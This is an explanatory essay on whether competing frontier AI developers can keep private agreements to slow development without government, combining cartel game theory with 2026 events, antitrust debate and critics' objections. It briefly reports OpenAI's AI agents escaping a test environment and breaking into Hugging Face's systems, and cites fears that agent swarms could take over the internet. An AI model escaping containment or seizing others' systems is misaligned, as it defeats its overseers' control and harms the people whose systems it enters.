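# Whether competing AI developers can sustain private agreements to restrain themselves without government

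## What a private restraint agreement is, and how AI developers came to consider one

*Frontier developers* are the handful of companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability yet reached. They include OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; Google, whose AI laboratory is Google DeepMind; Meta; and Elon Musk's xAI. These companies compete for customers, researchers and capital, but in 2026 several of their leaders said publicly that development should slow down so that safety work could catch up. Many people in the industry added that no company could risk slowing down alone.

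If they are right, the companies need either a government that slows all of them or an agreement among themselves. A *restraint agreement* is an understanding among rival firms to limit how fast they develop, what they release or which risks they take. *Pacing* means advancing capabilities more slowly than a firm could, so that safety work keeps up. A *pause* is the extreme case of pacing. *Racing* means advancing capabilities as fast as possible. A firm *defects* when it breaks a restraint agreement while the other parties keep it.

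Economists have studied similar promises for decades in cartels, whose members agree to produce less than they could in order to keep prices up. AI developers would agree to advance more slowly than they could in order to limit danger. The difference in motive may matter legally, but both kinds of agreement are hard to sustain because each member does best when it breaks the promise and everyone else keeps it.

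### Four arrangements that look alike

A firm may slow down alone. On 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced that the company had put off pretraining (the first stage of training) for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. In the passage reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), he calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. No rival gave anything in return. Anthropic chose the length of the delay and will extend it if safety progress by January does not satisfy the company, according to the Associated Press report in WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical post on the Tech Trenches blog, objects that nobody outside the company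 saw the original November date. It grants that the company probably did delay something, since Anthropic had mentioned a delay in its share prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk.

A conditional pledge commits a firm to slow down if its rivals do, and changes nothing until then. Anthropic took this position in June 2026, when it indicated that it would expect to pause if other developers verifiably did so. The same blogger called that "a pledge that never has to be kept, because one of them never will." This criticism is fair while only one firm has made the pledge. But agreements consist of conditional promises, so two firms that both mean theirs and can check on each other have in effect agreed.

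In a mutual agreement, each firm restrains itself on the condition that the others do too. The parties have to settle what they will limit, how they will measure it, how long the limit lasts, and what the others may do if one of them breaks it, all of which a firm acting alone can leave vague. By early December 2026, no group of frontier developers had announced such an agreement on the speed of development.

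Finally, firms may make their promises to a government. Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and Musk's SpaceX have signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary set of commitments on internal controls. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that they met officials on 3 December to set dates. Each company is to have an external auditor by the end of 2026, and an independent board committee is to meet by 31 January 2027 to review compliance. The published milestones do not entitle one signatory to respond if another falls short, nor do they address how fast anyone trains the next model.

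### Why a private agreement has to enforce itself

Firms keep ordinary contracts partly because a court can award damages against whoever breaks them. Rivals who agree privately to slow down cannot count on a court to enforce their agreement, and a court might well find the agreement itself illegal. The agreement therefore has to be *self-enforcing*, meaning that even without a court or regulator, each party keeps it because it would lose more than it gained by breaking it.

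A simple game makes the requirement exact. In every period (say, every generation of models), two developers each choose whether to restrain themselves or to race. The profits below are in illustrative units, not estimates from data.

| | Rival restrains | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm restrains** | 10 for each | firm 0, rival 16 |
| **Firm races** | firm 16, rival 0 | 4 for each |

Suppose first that the firms meet only once. If its rival restrains itself, a firm earns 16 by racing and 10 by restraining itself. If its rival races, the firm earns 4 by racing and nothing by restraining itself. Racing is better in both cases, so both firms race and each earns 4, although each would have earned 10 if both had restrained themselves. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* uses the name for the laboratories' position.

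Repetition changes the answer, because a firm that cheats today has to live with its rival tomorrow. Let δ be the *discount factor*, the weight between 0 and 1 that a firm gives to the next period's profit relative to this period's. Suppose that both firms start by restraining themselves and that, if either ever races, both race from then on. A firm that always keeps the agreement earns

10 + 10δ + 10δ² + … = 10/(1 − δ).

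A firm that cheats earns 16 once and 4 in every period afterwards:

16 + 4δ + 4δ² + … = 16 + 4δ/(1 − δ).

Keeping the agreement pays at least as well when 10/(1 − δ) ≥ 16 + 4δ/(1 − δ). Multiplying both sides by (1 − δ) gives 10 ≥ 16 − 12δ, and so

δ ≥ (16 − 10)/(16 − 4) = 0.5.

A firm that cheats gains 6 now but loses 6 in every later period, when it earns 4 instead of 10. So a firm keeps the agreement only if it values next period's profit at least half as much as this period's.

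A firm that discounts money at 10 per cent a year, with one period a year, has a discount factor of about 0.91, which easily meets this condition. But δ also has to reflect the chance that there will be a next period in which the rival can retaliate. If a firm sees even odds that the next generation of models will settle the contest for good, it must halve its δ to about 0.45, which is too low to meet the condition, so it cheats. Much of the disagreement about whether AI developers can sustain such agreements is in effect about the value of δ.

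When δ is above 0.5, mutual restraint is a stable outcome, but so is permanent racing, because a firm that expects its rival to race does best by racing too. Patience therefore makes an agreement possible but does not guarantee one. If both firms know which period is the last, restraint fails from the start, because nobody can punish cheating in the last period, so both firms cheat then, which leaves nothing to lose by cheating in the period before, and so on back to the first. If the firms return to restraint after two periods of racing, the cheat loses only 6δ + 6δ², and δ must be at least about 0.62 to deter cheating. The model also offers the same profits in every period, whereas a developer that pulls ahead may stay ahead.

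The economist James Friedman proved the general result in "A Non-cooperative Equilibrium for Supergames" (1971). If firms are patient enough, the threat of returning to ordinary competition can sustain any outcome that gives each of them more than ordinary competition does. George Stigler had argued in "A Theory of Oligopoly" (1964) that the practical problem with a cartel is policing it, because members cut prices in secret and the others have to infer the cheating from the customers they lose.

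Four conditions for success come from this work and the economics of cartels that followed it. First, there should be few firms. With many sellers, each finds it harder to tell a rival's cheating from bad luck, and the temptation to cheat is also greater. In the textbook case where *n* firms share a market equally and any one of them can capture the whole market by undercutting, the required discount factor is 1 − 1/*n*, which is 0.5 for two firms and 0.8 for five. Second, the firms' conduct should be visible. Stigler observed that a public buyer who opens sealed bids in front of everyone greatly helps a cartel, since each member sees at once who undercut the price. Third, punishment should be credible, meaning that the firms would want to carry it out when the time came. In the game above they would, because against a rival that races, racing earns 4 and continued restraint earns 0. Fourth,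 there should be barriers to entry. Friedman's model has a fixed set of firms, but in a real market a newcomer outside the agreement can take the profit its members forgo.

At first look, the small number of frontier AI developers favors an agreement, but compliance would be hard to check because training runs, unlike product launches, are not public. It is harder to judge whether developers could punish violations and whether new competitors would undermine the agreement. Punishing a violator by returning to racing might bring on the danger the agreement was meant to avoid. Few companies can afford to train a frontier model, but Amodei puts Chinese developers only six to twelve months behind American ones most of the time.

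### From the June essay to the September replies

The proposal that rival developers slow down together came from inside the industry in June 2026. The Anthropic Institute, which is part of Anthropic, published an essay on *recursive self-improvement*, the prospect of an AI system that can design and develop its own successor without human help. The essay closes with a call for a slowdown, which Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, interpreted as raising the possibility of a coordinated and verified pause. Axios dated the call to 4 June and described Anthropic as the first frontier laboratory to ask explicitly for a globally coordinated pause mechanism. Anthropic disclosed at the same time that Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of the company's code.

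On 28 July, employees of the leading laboratories published a letter titled "Pacing the Frontier", which more than 1,200 people signed. A week earlier, OpenAI had revealed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. The signatories included Amodei and several of his co-founders, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, and Anca Dragan, who heads AI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They acknowledged that "intense competitive pressure" kept any one laboratory from slowing down alone.

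The signatories wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" and made the modest request that the US government support an international effort to build those tools. They did not call on any company to slow down at that point. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan that they wanted the option of a pause later, backed by a third party, rather than a pause now. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his company had helped shape the wording and that he had discussed the need for pacing with White House officials. This first joint statement from the industry's own staff, addressed to the US government, shows that people in rival firms saw the same problem, but it gives little sign that they expected the firms to solve it by themselves.

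On 12 September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writing that companies "must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". He gave two reasons. First, AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer because AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors. Second, the Hugging Face attack had persuaded him that a swarm of agents that was more capable but no better aligned with human intentions could do catastrophic damage. He feared that within six to twelve months such a swarm might be able to take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers. Calls for a pause in 2023 had made little sense to him because the models of that time were too weak for researchers to learn much about the risks from them. He argued that now even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could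 greatly reduce the danger, provided that developers spent it on alignment.

His plan has three steps:

1. Each frontier developer gives embedded evaluators, independent assessors with continuing, employee-like access to its systems and training, the means to check on its safety practices.
2. Frontier companies in democratic countries coordinate on common safety standards and on "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress".
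3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, so far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed to the evaluators immediately, regardless of what its rivals did. Only the second step involves a restraint agreement in the strict sense, and Amodei added there that some of the most useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging, and will require government support". He said that pacing does not mean halting training. He also argued that coordination would give developers more time without taking away their commercial advantage. This closely fits the game, in which firms stuck at 4 each could move to 10 each if they moved together.

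The replies came within days and were warmer than the firms' rivalry would suggest. Altman called the evaluators a "great idea" and said that OpenAI would admit them too. He also said that OpenAI welcomed a federal framework but did not need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption to address safety (Associated Press, *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, ABC News, 2026). Musk endorsed the call and proposed that competing laboratories test one another's models before release (Fladgate, *AI Round-Up*, 2026). Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, also supported the call. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta did not, arguing that laboratories already have strong natural incentives to move at a safe pace.

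These endorsements should be discounted somewhat. Fladgate counted four heads of leading laboratories in favour of a slowdown, but Hassabis had stopped running Google's AI work in August and remained as Google DeepMind's chair, according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026), so he was not obviously speaking for Google. Altman matched a promise about access for evaluators, but neither he nor Musk named a speed limit that his company would accept, or said what it would do if another company exceeded one.

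### The talks, and where they stand in December

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had begun discussing a standards body before Amodei's essay appeared, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that the three were working on one, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Chris Lehane of OpenAI told the press that Anthropic had proposed a limited government waiver so that companies could coordinate on safety without antitrust trouble, but that he thought the three did not need one for this work. Business Today, which carried his remarks, also wrote that Altman had reportedly told employees the body would have to be created without the US government leading the effort.

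On 24 September The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies hoped to launch the group by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, without government oversight. They tentatively planned to call it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reported that they had modelled it on FINRA, the organisation through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves. It would set rules for how developers test models before release and report safety incidents, and decide which outside auditors are qualified. The companies had not said what enforcement powers it would have.

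A Chinese account of the same reporting, 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, adds that the body would also define how laboratories carry out the voluntary safety commitments they have already made, and that the working group was still debating whether the body should run its own tests. The planners did not expect the first round of assessments to cover Meta or many developers of open-source models, though models that reached the threshold could be included later. The reported functions all concern which risks a developer may take, and none limits how fast it may advance. *AI Giants Saying AI Is Moving Too Fast Discussed Creating a New* (International Business Times, 2026) suggests, however, that such a body could set checkpoints for developers to pass as their models grow more powerful. Such checkpoints would bring the body much closer to pacing.

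The companies had first wanted a body with federal oversight, but the plan stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration. According to 李, Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, had both openly opposed it, and the White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before the government intervened further. President Trump dismissed the safety warnings as a "hoax", criticised the demand for guardrails and attacked Anthropic and OpenAI on social media for trying to slow development. For the time being, the companies could coordinate only through a private agreement.

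By December the emphasis had moved back towards legislation. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) reported that Anthropic had begun to work with embedded evaluators and set out principles for a law. He called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build the technology first. According to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*, he wanted Congress to make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using their latest models to train new ones, and to let the government temporarily halt a dangerous model. Hours later Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Amodei also wrote that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution", a line quoted in thezvi's *On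 Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

The companies have continued to endorse weaker guidelines. On 4 December, executives from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia attended the launch at Buckingham Palace of the Dumfries House Principles for AI, which The National described as industry-backed guidelines that are not meant to shape future regulation. By that date, neither the three companies nor the press had reported that the Standards Authority had launched or collapsed, and the period in which the companies hoped to open it had only just begun.

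## Four answers to whether the firms can restrain themselves

People who argue about pacing fall into roughly four camps. Some think the firms can restrain themselves unaided, and others think they can if the government gives them legal cover. A third camp thinks only a law binding every firm will hold. The fourth objects to rivals setting the pace at all, whether or not they can. The camps overlap. Amodei argued for legal cover in September and for a law in November, and OpenAI supports legislation but says the company need not wait for it.

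### The firms can do it alone

OpenAI argues this from its own experience. Altman and Brockman wrote in *People must remain in control of the future*, OpenAI's statement calling for limits on superintelligence, that the company increasingly makes serious safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories work to comparable standards. In September it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models, "at a real competitive cost to OpenAI". Common standards would reduce that disadvantage, since a careful firm does not fall behind rivals that have to be equally careful.

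Altman and Brockman propose that developers limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, and relax the limit as confidence in safety methods grows. Developers would also have to show that they had sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. At the first threshold, they would have to show that people could still monitor what the model was doing.

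Eight days earlier, Jakub Pachocki had proposed log-perplexity as a measure for setting thresholds. Log-perplexity is a model's average error in predicting the next piece of text, and it falls as models improve. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* reports that he asked developers to commit to common limits that they would not cross until they had reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. OpenAI published its own figures as a first step. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) thanked the company for doing so despite a real disadvantage to itself, which he says the independent evaluator METR confirmed.

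The case has four premises:

1. The firms whose conduct matters are few enough to settle terms among themselves.
2. They share the danger. A disaster at one firm would harm the others too, so each has its own reason to want all of them to be careful.
3. They can agree on a measure of capability, which turns a promise to be careful into a limit that others can check.
4. They can begin under existing law, and would lose more by waiting for a government than they would gain from its help.

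Amodei does not hold this view, but he provides some of the best support for it. In September he wrote that every frontier company should act as if the Hugging Face attack had happened to it, which applies the idea of a shared danger in practice. He also gave a reason for haste in an essay that *US government should have authority to block dangerous AI models* (Turan, 2026) reported on in June. He warned that Congress can take several years to act, and that in that time AI can go from a toy to "the full country of geniuses".

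The legal premise rests mainly on a statement by Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global policy, that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google need no antitrust waiver for their safety talks. But his assurance doesn't cover everything the argument requires. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety*, which relays Bloomberg's report, adds that the talks appeared to concern cooperation on safety and not a broader agreement to slow or halt development. A common ceiling on capability would go much further, because it would limit what each firm may build.

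Altman and Brockman also do not say who would decide that a firm had crossed a threshold or what the other firms would then do, and without those details their limits are not self-enforcing. The Vanguard USA found no sign that any other developer had agreed to Pachocki's ceiling, although Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that Amodei welcomed the measure. The standards body that the three companies are planning might fill the gap. It is reportedly modeled on FINRA, but Brookings' *With AI, we need both competition and safety* (2024) notes that FINRA answers to a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission. A body without government oversight would lack the public authority that backs FINRA's rules.

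OpenAI claims that the firms can start restraining themselves now and the law can follow. Lehane said that the company would support the federal framework that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, have proposed.

### They can do it if government clears the way

Nicholas Felstead, an AI policy fellow at the Center for Law & AI Risk, thinks that companies' lawyers are stopping agreements that their executives and engineers want. In *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (2026), he argues that the perception that enforcers might act is enough to deter cautious companies, even from cooperation that would survive in court. OpenAI and Anthropic evaluated each other's models in 2025, but only models that they had already released. Felstead suggests that fear of regulators may explain why they went no further. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination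 to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) also holds that the laboratories themselves have a means of making development safer, and names antitrust worries as an obstacle to using it.

Amodei's September essay gave government a small but necessary role. He thought it would help if the US government mediated discussions between laboratories "or at least enable[d]" them. The government would not have to join the discussions, but it would have to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", as quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*.

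Anyone who takes this position has to believe the following:

1. The firms want to coordinate, and would largely keep an agreement once they had made it.
2. Fear of antitrust liability is the main thing that stops them.
3. Officials can remove that fear by saying in advance what they will allow, without choosing the firms' limits for them.
4. Officials can draw the permission tightly enough that the firms cannot use it to fix prices or shut out newcomers.

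Felstead offers several ways to give the permission. The Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which both enforce antitrust law, could reissue the guidelines on collaboration among competitors that they withdrew in December 2024, and add explicit protection for AI safety research. A laboratory could ask the Department of Justice to review a specific plan before carrying it out. Congress could amend the statute that protects joint research to also cover limits on output that reduced a demonstrable risk, for a limited time and under review. The two agencies issued similar guidance in 2014, when they announced that sharing technical information about cyber threats was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. Brookings wanted them to go further for AI and make clear that collaboration on safety is "not only allowed, but also expected".

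Officials have responded coolly to the idea of an exemption, partly because they think safety work is already lawful. Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, said any frontier laboratory with a concern "would get a meeting". Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the division, said legitimate collaboration on safety needs no exemption because antitrust law does not prohibit it. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, said that regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging". Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*, which collects these remarks, says there is still room for guidance. Ferguson may agree, since he voted against withdrawing the old guidelines.

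If Woodward and Kanter are right, a waiver would add little to joint testing or incident reporting and would add most to an agreement on speed. The 2014 statement is a poor guide to such an agreement, because a firm can describe a computer virus to a rival without revealing its plans but would struggle to agree on a pace of development without revealing them. The bill that Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff have proposed does not appear to cover agreements on speed either. According to Asianet Newsable, it would let companies share information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese attempts to extract their data. *AI Pacing Agreements*, by the law firm Holland & Knight, finds only partial protection in the existing statutes and concludes that government engagement is important.

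Felstead explained in June that the permission matters for a pause in particular because a pause needs verification, duties to notify rivals and consequences for defection to work, and these would also prove to a court that competitors had made an agreement. Without permission, the firms may therefore be legally safest with an agreement too vague to work.

A waiver would still leave the firms just as tempted to cheat, because legal permission doesn't change the payoffs in the two-firm game. It would let them more openly monitor each other and agree in advance on how to respond to cheating. This would help a great deal if the firms already had enough reason to cooperate, but very little otherwise.

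### Only a binding rule will hold

Well before any laboratory had proposed a joint pause, Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield wrote in "The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development" (2019) that a race to the bottom on safety is a collective action problem. Each developer expects to gain by defecting, as in the two-firm game. Felstead, who quotes the passage, adds that each laboratory may also believe it is more careful than the others and conclude that it should keep going. In 2023 tens of thousands of people signed an open letter asking every laboratory to pause large training runs for six months, but none did.

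Askell and her co-authors listed five conditions that make cooperation more likely, and four of them correspond to payoffs in the two-firm game. Cooperation becomes easier as the reward for mutual restraint rises (10 in the game), the loss from restraining oneself alone shrinks (0), the gain from exploiting a rival's restraint shrinks (16), and the outcome when both firms race gets worse (4). The fifth condition is trust that the others will cooperate. Most of the paper's recommendations were ways to improve these conditions. People who conclude that only a law will do therefore accept the paper's account of what makes cooperation likely, but are more pessimistic than Askell and her co-authors about whether the recommendations would work.

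Their pessimism needs four premises:

1. Each firm gains by defecting, and the prospect of future dealings does not deter it, because a large enough lead may be permanent.
2. A single defector can endanger everyone, so an agreement that most firms keep is not good enough.
3. The firms have no punishment except to start racing again, which brings back the danger.
4. A government can pass a law in time, apply it to every firm that matters and enforce it.

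Amodei now bases his argument on the danger from a single defector. He wrote in November that even if Anthropic and most other frontier companies operated completely safely, "the defection of one company" would be enough to put the public at risk. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports his conclusion that only a mandate can ensure that every company complies. This differs from the collective action argument, which predicts that private agreements will collapse. By Amodei's reasoning, an agreement could last for years among all but one of the firms and still fail to protect the public.

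The law he outlined would apply only to frontier companies. They would assess the risks of a new frontier model when they began to train it, when they began to use it internally and when they put it on sale, and they would report serious incidents. Government agencies or licensed third parties would test models for dangers involving biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and national security. The government could block a release, an internal deployment or a training run under a defined procedure that guarded against arbitrary decisions. Every firm would have to admit embedded evaluators.

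Two further principles deal with speed. The first is the wait of 60 to 90 days before a model helps to build its successors. It would cover only much more capable models and exempt safety work, and a qualified agency could extend it. The second would stop firms from training or deploying models beyond certain capability thresholds unless safety has improved to match. Amodei prefers this to caps on computing power. According to Diario TI, he would let a qualified agency set the thresholds and proposed no values himself.

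Anthropic already observes a voluntary waiting period of 14 days. Amodei concedes that this is much shorter than the two or three months he wants in law, and he presents the company's voluntary measures as experiments. Still, the gap is what one would expect if the collective action argument is right, because Anthropic's rivals remain free to adopt no waiting period at all.

Between his two essays, Amodei changed his position on who should control the pace much more than his position on regulation in general. In June he had already asked for "more serious and binding regulation", with power to block or reverse the release of models that failed mandatory tests. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* explained that "transparency alone is no longer sufficient". In September he wanted governments to require embedded evaluators at every frontier company, but he left the rate of progress to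 coordination among the companies. By November he wanted the proposed statute to cover the rate of progress as well. He also described the coordination step differently in November, when he summarised it as "democratic governments and industry" governing the pace together, whereas in September only "frontier AI companies" were to coordinate.

Critics of Anthropic's chief executive doubt that the company lobbies for what he writes. Diario TI notes that an Anthropic draft bill, which came to light in October, would have overridden state laws, whereas the proposal in the November essay would leave states free to go further. It also cites Charlie Bullock of LawAI, who says the company's lobbying aims for minimal oversight.

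The premise about government is the weakest of the four. Mowshowitz supports much of the plan but does not see how a law could specify a risk report that a reluctant company couldn't easily game. Passing any law may be even harder. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, but Steven Cohen of Columbia University told Stanton he expects the Trump administration to veto whatever they pass. Some who want binding rules think Amodei's would be too weak. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to outlaw superintelligent AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*.

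### Rivals should not set the pace even if they can

Dave Karpf, who has spent years analyzing the manifestos of technology executives, argues in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that the AI industry should not police itself. He believes that Amodei is sincere and agrees with him that commercial incentives drive a race to the bottom. But in his view Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic, which he thinks is winning the race, and the company can revise them whenever they get in its way. He also observes that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's stock market listing.

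Karpf's best argument is about the embedded evaluators. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work inside banks, but Karpf points out that the government requires banks to accept those supervisors and can impose heavy fines. He also asks who would pay the evaluators. He has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. If evaluators earn similar salaries, he argues, the money will come from people with a deep stake in Anthropic. If they earn a fifth as much as the Anthropic employees doing the same work beside them, they will eventually apply for jobs at Anthropic. He expects the result to resemble the relationship between the energy company Enron and its auditor, Arthur Andersen.

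Others suspect the leading firms want to protect their profits. The New Republic's *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI* reports that Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, described their request to relax competition rules as "a cartel by any other name". David Sacks, a venture capitalist who co-chairs President Trump's council of science advisers, accused Anthropic of seeking regulatory capture, meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* reports similar doubts among lawmakers, regulators and smaller technology companies.

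Others think each firm should answer for its own safety. According to Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir*, Mark Zuckerberg argues that laboratories have a strong incentive to correct their own models because consumers will never buy a dangerous product. Kanter says that AI firms "do not need to coordinate" to deliver safe products. Lina Khan, a former chair of the FTC, would also rely on the courts. In her newspaper essay *Slippery slop*, she points out that product liability, negligence and consumer protection laws already apply to AI companies, and that executives can be personally liable for unlawful acts. She cites Meta as a warning. It set up schemes to govern itself from about 2018, but jury trials have since revealed that it was concealing evidence of serious harm to children and teenagers.

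Together these critics rely on four claims:

1. Rivals that set limits together will choose limits that protect their own position.
2. Evaluators who depend on the firms for access and pay will not stand up to them.
3. Customers, courts and existing law can make each firm answer for its own product, without any agreement among rivals.
4. Decisions about a danger to the public belong to institutions that the public can hold to account.

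No critic holds all four answers in the same form. Zuckerberg trusts the market to punish unsafe products, while Karpf calls a race among unencumbered companies a recipe for the worst outcomes. Khan wants Congress to add mandatory testing and independent supervision and to break up the largest companies, so her position is close to that of people who think only a binding rule will hold. Amodei agrees that regulation should not weaken liability but denies that liability is enough on its own, and Mowshowitz quotes him with approval. Amodei is probably right about catastrophes, because courts award damages after the harm and no company can pay for a disaster that costs more than the company is worth.

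The New Republic describes the federal bank regulators as "pretty much the poster child for regulatory capture", because bankers can bluff officials who do not fully understand a fast-changing business. If that is right, supervised banks differ less from self-policing laboratories than Karpf suggests, although a regulator can still levy fines, which an outsider invited in by a laboratory cannot do.

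How far an agreement protects incumbents depends on its terms. If all the firms advance at the same reduced rate, the leader stays in front. If they all stop at a fixed level of capability, the followers can catch up. Costly tests favor large firms over small ones, unless the rules exempt developers far from the frontier, as Amodei's proposed law would. But no terms can remove the suspicion entirely, because each firm in the two-firm game keeps its word in order to earn more than it would if both raced. Gomez would call those extra earnings the profit of a cartel. His charge wouldn't apply to an agreement that made no firm richer, but the firms would then need another reason to keep it.

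### The facts on which the answers turn

Evidence can settle much of this debate, but not who ought to set the pace. The central question is whether a firm stands to lose more from a shared disaster than it could gain by winning the race. An agreement may hold with little help if the potential loss is larger, but otherwise a waiver will not save it. Whether an agreement holds also depends on whether firms can see what their rivals are training, because they cannot punish cheating without detecting it.

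People who want a binding rule assume that only a government can punish a developer that breaks an agreement. They would be wrong if suppliers and investors shared by several developers could do so by withholding chips or capital. Developers outside the agreement, including those in China, are a problem for everyone who wants developers to slow down. They might take the business that members give up, and an American law might not bind them either.

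Lehane and Felstead disagree about how much the firms can do without permission. The answer depends on how American courts would treat an agreement on the speed of AI development. Karpf's suspicion can be tested against history, because companies in AI and in older industries have promised restraint before, and some of those promises became expensive to keep.

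## Whether shared danger outweighs the prize for winning

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. "I think so," he said. Amodei agreed that this would be better for the world but said an enforceable agreement was very hard to get. The economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh begin *Racing to Ruin* (2026) with this exchange because it matches the high-risk case in their theory, in which a firm wants to stop if and only if its rival stops too. When the risk is low compared with the profit from advancing, a firm keeps going whatever its rival does.

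Whether shared danger can keep AI developers restrained depends on how the loss from a disaster compares with the gain from getting ahead. Two models published in the autumn of 2026 cover this comparison. In one, danger alone can hold an agreement together, while in the other, the prize for winning drives firms to race at a level of risk they would not choose jointly.

### How danger can sustain restraint

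The first model comes from Fudenberg and Koh's second paper, *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (2026). Two firms each choose, at every moment, how fast to develop, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed). A firm's capability is the sum of its past progress. A separate safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research and society's preparations, rises at a fixed speed *g* between 0 and 1.

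While the more capable firm stays at or below the threshold, nobody is in danger. Once it goes above, both firms face a *hazard rate*, the chance per unit of time that a disaster occurs, given that none has occurred yet. The rate stays the same or rises as the gap widens. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits, whichever was ahead.

Until then, a firm's profit grows at a rate α as its own capability advances at full speed, and shrinks at a smaller rate β as its rival's does. If both advance at full speed, each firm's profit grows at α − β. The firms discount future profits at a rate *r*, which must exceed α − β for total discounted profit to be finite.

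Fudenberg and Koh compare a racing strategy, in which a firm always develops at full speed, with a pacing strategy. Under the pacing strategy, firms that are level with each other race up to the safety threshold and then advance with it at speed *g*. If they are level but slightly above the threshold, they pause until it reaches them. If one firm is behind, it races to catch up, and the leader chooses whether and when to wait for it.

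A strategy pair is an equilibrium if neither firm can gain by changing its strategy while the other's stays the same. If both firms on the threshold slow from full speed to *g*, each loses profit growth of (1 − *g*)(α − β), and both escape the hazard. If a leader slows down while its rival keeps racing, it loses more, (1 − *g*)α, because the rival's progress keeps reducing its profit. The theorem gives cutoffs based on these two losses.

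| Hazard rate | Which strategies are equilibria |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − *g*)(α − β) | Racing only |
| From (1 − *g*)(α − β) to (1 − *g*)α | Both racing and pacing |
| Above (1 − *g*)α | Pacing only |

When the hazard varies with the distance above the threshold, the table shows an "effective" rate, which is the constant rate that would give racing from the threshold the same value as the varying hazard does.

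Suppose, for illustration, that joint progress at full speed raises each firm's profit by 0.10 a year, that safety advances at 0.4 of full speed, that the discount rate is 0.15, and that the hazard above the threshold is a constant λ. For each unit of present profit, permanent joint pacing is worth

1/(0.15 − 0.4 × 0.10) = 1/0.11 ≈ 9.1,

and permanent joint racing is worth

1/(0.15 − 0.10 + λ) = 1/(0.05 + λ).

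Pacing is worth more once λ exceeds 0.06 a year, which is a chance of disaster of roughly 6 per cent each year.

That compares joint payoffs, which in most games would not show whether either firm would cheat. In the two-firm game with profits of 10, 16, 4 and 0, both firms always prefer joint restraint to joint racing, but impatient firms still cheat. Here, however, 0.06 is also the lower cutoff in the theorem, since (1 − 0.4) × 0.10 = 0.06. The two match because each firm sees at once what the other does. A cheating firm builds no lead before its rival responds, so the period in which it would have earned 16 disappears, and it can only exchange joint pacing for joint racing. If a firm can hide its progress for a while, it again has a reason to cheat.

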